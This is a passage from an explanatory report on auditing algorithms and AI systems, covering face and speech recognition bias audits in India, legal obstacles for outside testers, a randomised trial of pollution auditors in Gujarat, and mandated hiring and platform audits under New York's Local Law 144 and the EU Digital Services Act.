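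Jain and Parsheera read the Face++ result as a sign that companies apply "band-aid measures" to the problem a particular study has exposed. That is plausible, but the photographs also differed from those in earlier tests. Many of the candidates' portraits are scans of paper prints, and Jaiswal and colleagues link to the same Election Commission website as an example of scanned pictures that such services may have to handle. If scanning explained the whole result, Amazon and Microsoft should also have done far worse than in earlier tests, but their error rates were fairly similar.

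Jaiswal and colleagues also tested the software on a set of 142 portraits of people from New Delhi. Face++ was 19 percentage points less accurate on the women than on the men, Amazon was 4 points less accurate, and Microsoft showed no gap. The Face++ gap amounts to only about ten misclassified women, but it is in the same direction as the gap in the much larger set. In 2017, too, nearly all of Face++'s errors were women it labelled as men. The 2018 update seems to have reduced this tendency for the kinds of faces in the test but left much of it in place for Indian women.

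Most of *Two-Face* is about people from other places. Its main contribution was to test the services on photographs degraded with a free image editor to imitate grainy filters, dirty surveillance cameras and newspaper print. After the team added grain to 1,600 small pictures of celebrities, Amazon's service found a face in only 20. Microsoft's found 683, but its gap in gender accuracy between white women and Black people rose from 1 percentage point to 36. On the New Delhi portraits with the newsprint filter, Amazon's service was 58 points less accurate on men than on women, while Face++ was 63 points less accurate on women than on men. The researchers chose how strong to make the filters, so these figures don't estimate error rates in real use, but they show that a service can be almost equally accurate across groups on clean pictures and very unequally accurate on bad ones. Some of the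 same researchers later built a set of faces centred on the Global South, presented in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*.

### A speech audit that nearly blamed the wrong party

Mislabelled data can mislead an independent auditor as easily as a company. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) set out to repeat an American study in which five companies' speech recognition software made about twice as many errors on Black speakers as on white ones. They recorded 112 Indian high school and college students from cities and rural areas, all of whom spoke English as a second language, and ran the recordings through software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

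The standard measure is the *word error rate*, which compares the software's text with a human transcript:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

The researchers hired freelance transcribers with backgrounds similar to those of workers at Indian AI firms. Measured against their transcripts, the software appeared to do much worse on rural students. After the researchers corrected the transcripts in two rounds, the difference disappeared, and all three services had error rates close to 10%, which the industry considers good.

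The transcribers, who came from cities, caused the mistake. Rural students made more grammatical errors, and the transcribers corrected them despite instructions not to. If a student said "she go to school", the software would write exactly that, the transcriber would write "she goes to school", and the difference would count as an error by the software. With 112 speakers, the study can't rule out a small real difference, but anyone who had published the first result would have accused three companies of a bias that the data did not support.

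The three Indian audits only partly support Galdon Clavell and Magaard's statement that all of them found performance that holds up on Western benchmarks but drops sharply on Indian faces and voices. The speech study did not find this pattern. *Two-Face* supports the statement only in part, since gender accuracy on its unaltered pictures was usually lowest for Black people. The best evidence for the statement is the Face++ result in Jain and Parsheera's study.

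Gender Shades is less open to this kind of error, because names, titles and photographs leave little doubt about a member of parliament's gender presentation. Jain and Parsheera used the gender that candidates had declared themselves. But they had no reliable labels for caste or religion, which are major grounds for discrimination in India, and they chose not to guess them from surnames. Their audit therefore can't show whether the services treat people of different castes and religions equally.

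### Legal risks for uninvited testers

The face auditors used each service much as a paying developer would. Other audits require fake accounts or automated data collection from websites, which companies often forbid in their terms of service. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes companies' attempts to deter or stop researchers. Spotify threatened legal action against researchers who had written about pirated music in its early history. Meta used legal threats to press AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, to end a study of Instagram. Meta also targeted New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and in 2021 it disabled their Facebook accounts, which ended their access without a court order.

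In March 2020, a US court ruled that research into discrimination does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and others had spent four years in court over the case, which concerned fictitious accounts on employment sites. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in a separate case, *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A company can still sue for breach of contract, and even a researcher who would win may be unable to afford the case.

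Bans on automated data collection don't always reflect what a company wants. Urman or one of her co-authors asked a large platform for permission to collect data automatically, and the platform agreed. But when the researcher asked for confirmation to show a journal, the platform's legal department advised against giving it. Broad bans have no downside for a company, and they also keep out commercial competitors. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial collection in 2021 but prohibited all automated collection by the end of 2022.

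Universities have similar incentives. Their lawyers tend to say no to audits, and ethics boards tend to say the matter is outside their remit, so researchers often go ahead without formal backing. The risk is greatest for junior researchers, whose next contract and sometimes residence permit may depend on avoiding a scandal. Urman and colleagues argue that this leaves tenured academics, a less diverse group, to choose which systems to audit, and that the field loses questions others would have asked.

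One remedy is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish testers who follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Protecting accounts matters because a tester who tries to provoke harmful answers looks much like a person who wants them. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose who tests them. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

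Lawmakers and regulators have only partly supported outside audits. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety and bias research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account rules rather than copyright law. The European Union has gone further. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act's data access rights do not extend to face analysis APIs.

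In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it authorise the testing and promise not to take legal action over it. It does not bind other companies, so a researcher repeating Gender Shades on one of their services could still lose their account partway through.

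## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by a company doesn't need a safe harbour but depends on that company for the fee. The best evidence on how this dependence affects an audit, and on how to reduce the damage, comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits at factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Four economists ran the trial in 2009 and 2010 with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

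### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit each year. The plants in the trial belonged to a class that hired private audit firms. The firm visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so the firms were second-party auditors under the contract rule, although the economists call them third-party.

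The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, auditors competed on price. Plants that disclosed a fee paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

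The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, complaining that the reports never led to anything. They lost in 2010, and according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court ordered the regulator to put the data to "meaningful use".

The researchers had a second team repeat some of the measurements to find out how false the reports were. The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, roughly soot and dust, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The second team found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

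Honest readings can bunch just below a limit if plants clean up only as much as they must, or if the regulator set the limit where most plants could already meet it. But in either case the second team's readings would have bunched too, and they didn't. That team also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

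### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
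3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* in advance.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The accuracy score started from the gap between the two readings of each pollutant:

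gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The researchers averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this score, so it penalises consistent bias more than careless measurement.

Late in the second year, the researchers compared auditors' readings with back-checks in both groups. The shares below are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

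| | Within the limit, by auditors | Within the limit, by back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants in the suspicious band for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Two features of the data make the exact figures less certain. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year. When the researchers reweighted the data to account for this, the fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19. The researchers also chose which plants under the old rules to back-check partly by whether their auditors worked under both sets of rules, so the 29-point gap may not hold exactly for the whole market.

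But that overlap also makes it possible to compare the same firm's readings under both sets of rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both at once. Over the two years, readings by the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

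The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had much more to fear from an honest report than plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit.

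### Why the auditors changed, and what the trial cannot separate

Under the old rules, auditors known for leniency got more work. The new rules stopped plants from rewarding a favorable report through the fee or punishing an unfavorable one by hiring someone else. A plant could still offer a bribe, but the back-checks made accepting one riskier, so the bribe had to be larger.

The higher fee alone would probably have done little to make the audits more accurate. The economists estimated that an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them received 21,000 rupees more per plant but spent 26,000 more on travel and laboratory work. An auditor whom nobody checked would therefore have earned more by accepting the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

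The new rules were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but some results offer clues. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the bonus can't explain the whole increase. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus was introduced, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules.

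These clues concern checking and bonuses. The trial has no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment and central payment, the two parts that made auditors independent of the plants. A sceptic could say that it shows the value of supervising auditors more than the value of freeing them from their clients. The economists argue that the parts depend on each other: back-checks do little if a lenient auditor still wins more clients, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

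An Italian reform comes closer to testing assignment alone. Mayors had appointed their own towns' auditors, but Italy began assigning the auditors at random. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, with larger effects where auditors had been at most risk of capture. The reform was phased in rather than run as a trial, and better town budgets are only indirect evidence of more truthful audits.

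Gujarat reformed its audit scheme in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL describes these two changes but doesn't mention back-checks or pay for accuracy in the statewide version. If the regulator left those out, the 80% improvement may not have carried over.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor, later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, lists mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from government inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. The auditors also measured noise only by day, although the law sets a separate limit for the night. The sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger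 than the plants in the trial, so these findings don't show that the trial's effect faded. But auditors can evidently do a poor job even when the plant doesn't choose them.

### Whether the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe auditors face the same conflict of interest wherever the auditee hires them. Cathy O'Neil's experience with her auditing clients shows that the pressure exists in AI.

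The remedies are harder to transfer to AI audits. Two teams can measure the dust in a chimney the same way and compare the result with a legal limit. Many AI audits have no agreed quantity to measure and no legal limit to compare it with. The measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model, for example, depended on which definition of sepsis the testers used. Two honest teams could therefore disagree widely, and a back-check would mean little unless someone had fixed the definition first.

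Face analysis is closer to the Gujarat case, because a second team can submit the same portraits and count the errors again. But the company may have changed the software in the meantime, as all three companies did after Gender Shades. Pollution varies from day to day too, but much of that variation averages out over hundreds of readings, whereas a software update can shift every result at once. For a back-check to work, the company would have to keep the audited version available. Saved inputs and outputs are a weaker substitute, because a second team could use them to find mistakes in the analysis but not to detect outputs the auditor made up.

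Back-checks also can't show whether an auditor measured the right thing. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants to measure, so a dishonest auditor had to falsify numbers. In an AI audit, whoever chooses the tests can get a favorable report without falsifying any. Raji and colleagues give the example of pymetrics, which helped frame the questions in its own "cooperative audit". Random assignment and central payment would not have prevented that unless someone other than the company had also set the scope.

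Random assignment suits a market with hundreds of similar plants and dozens of firms that can audit any of them. But only a few companies build frontier AI models, and an auditor may need a long time to understand one company's systems. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years, so that it doesn't have to learn a new client each time. Most AI auditors also lack the backing of a regulator with powers like the one in Gujarat, which can cut off a plant's electricity. Without some penalty, an honest report may change little, just as many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's predictor after the Michigan study.

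The evidence therefore supports having someone other than the AI company choose and pay the auditor, but it gives no reason to expect misleading reports to fall by 80%.

### Proposals drawn from other industries

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, draws on evidence from finance, food safety, vehicle inspection and other fields to propose rules for AI audits. It cites the Gujarat trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool of money distributed by the government. That summary omits the random assignment, back-checks and bonus, and the money was in fact raised for the study.

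The paper also cites similar evidence from car emissions testing and supplier audits. Car owners tend to abandon testing stations that fail their vehicles, and in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. The paper recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fee. Illinois's new law instead requires large AI developers to retain their own independent auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

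Raji and colleagues also want an oversight board for AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid the same firm, Arthur Andersen, for audits and for consulting, and Andersen was afraid of losing a lucrative client. A board for AI could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues are less sure about requiring companies to rotate auditors, because a new auditor has to learn the client's systems from scratch.

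The board would work alongside accreditation. The paper recommends accreditation by a professional body over a government licence, because licences reduce the supply of auditors and the evidence that they raise quality is mixed. It proposes opening accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Training seems to help. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and became more consistent after training and peer review. But Gujarat's auditors already held certificates under the old rules, so accreditation does not keep auditors honest if their clients can still shop around. California must open its auditor registry by January 2029 and will then bar unregistered auditors from audits that check compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

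For follow-up, Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, available at least in summary, so that a company can't hide a bad one. They accept some secrecy where it gives companies a reason to fix problems. The accounting board, for instance, does not publish the defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm corrects them within 12 months. Raji and colleagues also call for repeat audits after a product is released. Outsiders learned through repeat audits that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said it would stop.

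## Audits required by law in New York hiring and on large European platforms

Most companies that publish an outside audit of an AI system do so by choice, but two laws make it compulsory for some. New York City has required yearly audits of certain hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them of the largest online platforms and search engines. In both cases, the company with the legal duty hires and pays the auditor, so the audits are second-party.

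### Audits that two software makers bought

Two makers of hiring software, pymetrics and HireVue, had commissioned audits before New York passed its law in late 2021. Job applicants at a pymetrics client play short online games. A model compares their play with that of the client's current employees and recommends the applicants who play similarly. Pymetrics said it checked every model before release so that no race or gender group passed at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group.

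In summer 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined whether the company's code did this. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, explains that pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The team kept the right to publish any result except trade secrets after giving the company 30 days to fix problems, and it did not reveal its tests in advance. Northeastern's *Algorithm Audits* page publishes the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement that the lead auditor had to sign before seeing the code.

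The auditors had white-box access to pymetrics' source code and the working files from seven client projects, one of them with its full data. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding the code deliberately skewed data, but failed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

The contract limited the audit, though. The team agreed not to challenge the company's measure of fairness and not to test combined groups, such as Black women. It did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics carried out its yearly checks on models already in use. The Northeastern team wrote the audit report alone. Critics had objected to pymetrics employees being co-authors of a conference paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues.

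HireVue sells recorded video interviews and games that score candidates. It hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, to examine its ready-made tests for early-career candidates. Employers using these tests interview the highest-ranked candidates and reject the lowest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) says the work was not a comprehensive audit and left out the tests HireVue builds around a client's own measures of success. ORCAA relied mainly on interviews, asking HireVue staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail. It did not look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access.

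The audit did prompt one discovery, that the share of videos HireVue sent to human reviewers differed between ethnic groups. About 5% of videos went to a reviewer because they contained too little for the algorithm to score. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue then let the algorithm score those answers. This closed the gap in how often candidates reached a human reviewer, but ORCAA does not report whether it raised or lowered anyone's chances. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes it had made.

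The dispute began in January 2021, when HireVue quoted ORCAA in a press release as finding that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue's *Industry leadership* announcement presented the audit alongside its decision to drop visual analysis from new models. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported his accusation and noted that HireVue had decided to phase out facial analysis before ORCAA started work.

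HireVue replied that it had published the report and that the press release had named the specific use ORCAA examined. But the critics were right about whether that use was representative. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that it was "a representative use case", while ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

### What Local Law 144 requires

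New York's Local Law 144 takes some of these choices away from the company. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies only if the employer does one of three things:

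1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates can ask to be assessed another way, but the employer doesn't have to agree unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

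Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, summarise the law's definition of an independent auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. The audit fee apparently doesn't count as a stake. The law makes employers responsible for the audit because the city has no power over software makers based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor should get access, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

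### The impact ratio

The rules are much more precise about the statistic that the audit must report:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave out these combinations. Employers do not have to report ratios for age or disability.

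US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. This is the *four-fifths rule* that pymetrics used. It is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

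### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students check 391 employers for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the employers without a published audit are breaking the law. An employer might not use any such software, or might never have heard of the law. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the result to itself, or decided that its tool falls outside the definition. If two employers buy the same product, one that gives the software's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while one that gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't.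 Only the employer knows what weight it gives the score, and an outsider has no formal way to challenge its answer.

Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. A researcher can count the employers that publish audits but can't work out what share of covered employers they represent, because the total is unknown. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

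Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The researchers calculated that the fine could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in one. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

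The published audits are therefore a selected sample. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match this count.) Yet auditors in the companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. This pattern could result from selective publication or from employers dropping their worst tools, which the law was supposed to encourage, and the published figures can't show which happened.

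### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central register, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours assembling a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 2% in the earlier study, because its 13 different reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a few low ratios can affect a large share of the reports.

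Many audits miscalculated the required statistic, the impact ratio. The ratio can't be higher than 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 16% of the reports, auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when there are too few records. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which gives every group roughly equal scores regardless of how the software treats real applicants.

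Missing information about applicants affects far more audits. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

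highest possible rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the highest selection rate for any group was 50%. The reported ratio would be 0.9. If another 20 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the true selection rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 54.2%, and the ratio from 0.75 to 1.08. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants are spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to carry out these audits, discuss data reliability among the law's difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

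### How pooling hides a low ratio

The law also lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. A reader of one employer's audit often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits likely include results from the same underlying analyses.

Pooling can also make opposite disparities cancel out, as in this invented example:

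| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Receptionist | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research. With all jobs pooled, its software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for all other racial groups were also above 0.8, as pymetrics had reported.

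The researchers then looked at each position separately. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and statistically significant in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, after a correction for the number of tests (17.6% without it). The 10.6% of positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact.

These results don't contradict the 2020 audit. The Northeastern team confirmed that the code checked each model before release on a sample of past players of the games, but did not establish how the software treated real applicants. Applicants for a particular job may have differed from that sample, which would explain how a model could pass the check and still produce a low ratio in use. The team also made no claims about the customised models that some clients had.

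The later study also has gaps. About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers could not tell whom the employers hired or whether a fairer model would have served those employers as well. But the study shows that an audit's findings can depend on whether figures are pooled or separate. The city's guidance includes a worked example for data from several employers, which Bommasani and colleagues interpret as pooling all the data. An auditor who follows that example could miss all of these positions.

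pymetrics also appears among the audits published under the law. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), posted on Paramount's website, gives an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing. It notes "the current absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms. The law had fixed a formula without fixing how to collect the numbers that go into it.

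### Three quarters of test complaints went astray

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had relied mostly on complaints, so the comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's general hotline with complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires.

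DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and publication. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so DCWP had inspected only employers that had at least tried to comply. The comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other employers that might use such tools. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law did not let DCWP open investigations on its own, but the comptroller concluded that it could.

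DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring because most of the test complaints never reached it. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, technical help with reviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, and it would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

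The department has since become more aggressive generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect tougher and more sophisticated enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026 and has more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October 2026 the city was also working on a broader strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. More staff could catch bad audits quickly, but to find employers that failed to publish a required audit, they would have to ask employers that published none how they use their software.

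Local Law 144 relies partly on employers' fear that a low ratio will attract a federal discrimination case. A 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind such cases under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues consider the consequences unclear. If employers come to fear such cases less, they may be more willing to publish low ratios but have less reason to improve them.

### The European audits

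The Digital Services Act leaves platforms much less room to decide whether it applies to them. Platforms and search engines must publish their number of EU users every six months, and the European Commission designates those with at least 45 million a month as "very large". The Commission publishes the list, so a missing audit from a designated platform is a visible breach. Amazon and Zalando had to go to court to contest their designations.

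Article 37 of the Act requires each designated company to pay for an audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions and refrain from undue influence. The article also restricts who can do the work:

- The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to in the following 12.
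- It can't audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

These rules are stricter than New York's. But the company still picks the auditor and can replace one it finds too harsh, which plants under the new rules in the Gujarat trial could not do.

The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend changes unless the opinion is "positive". The company has one month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but regulators get the full text.

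The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, many of which concern AI systems such as the programs that choose what users see. Some duties are easy to check. For instance, a platform that recommends content must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can test whether that option works. It is much harder to judge whether a company has "diligently" assessed the risks its service poses to elections or to children's well-being. The Act has no numerical measure like the impact ratio for this. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it used to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who accepts those benchmarks with little scrutiny comes close to repeating the company's self-assessment.

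Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The foundation that runs Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist firm that also produced a fifth of the New York audit reports in the collection by Gerchick and colleagues. Negative overall opinions were common, but the conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion on one duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a company with a single failure gets the same label as a company with twenty.

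Audits are only one of the European Commission's sources of information. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, so its later fine against X did not originate with an audit. But the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which gives an auditor's recommendations more force than New York's fines do.

### Data for researchers whom the platform did not hire

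Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, outside researchers can request a platform's internal data by applying to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern the systemic risks that the platform poses in the EU, or the measures taken against them. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data, or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator then rules on the objection.

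This right of access comes closer to a third-party audit than anything in Article 37, because the platform neither chooses nor pays the researcher, but it doesn't extend to hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues got their data because pymetrics volunteered it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. They recommend that legislators consider a similar right for hiring algorithms.

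### Scope, standards and enforcement

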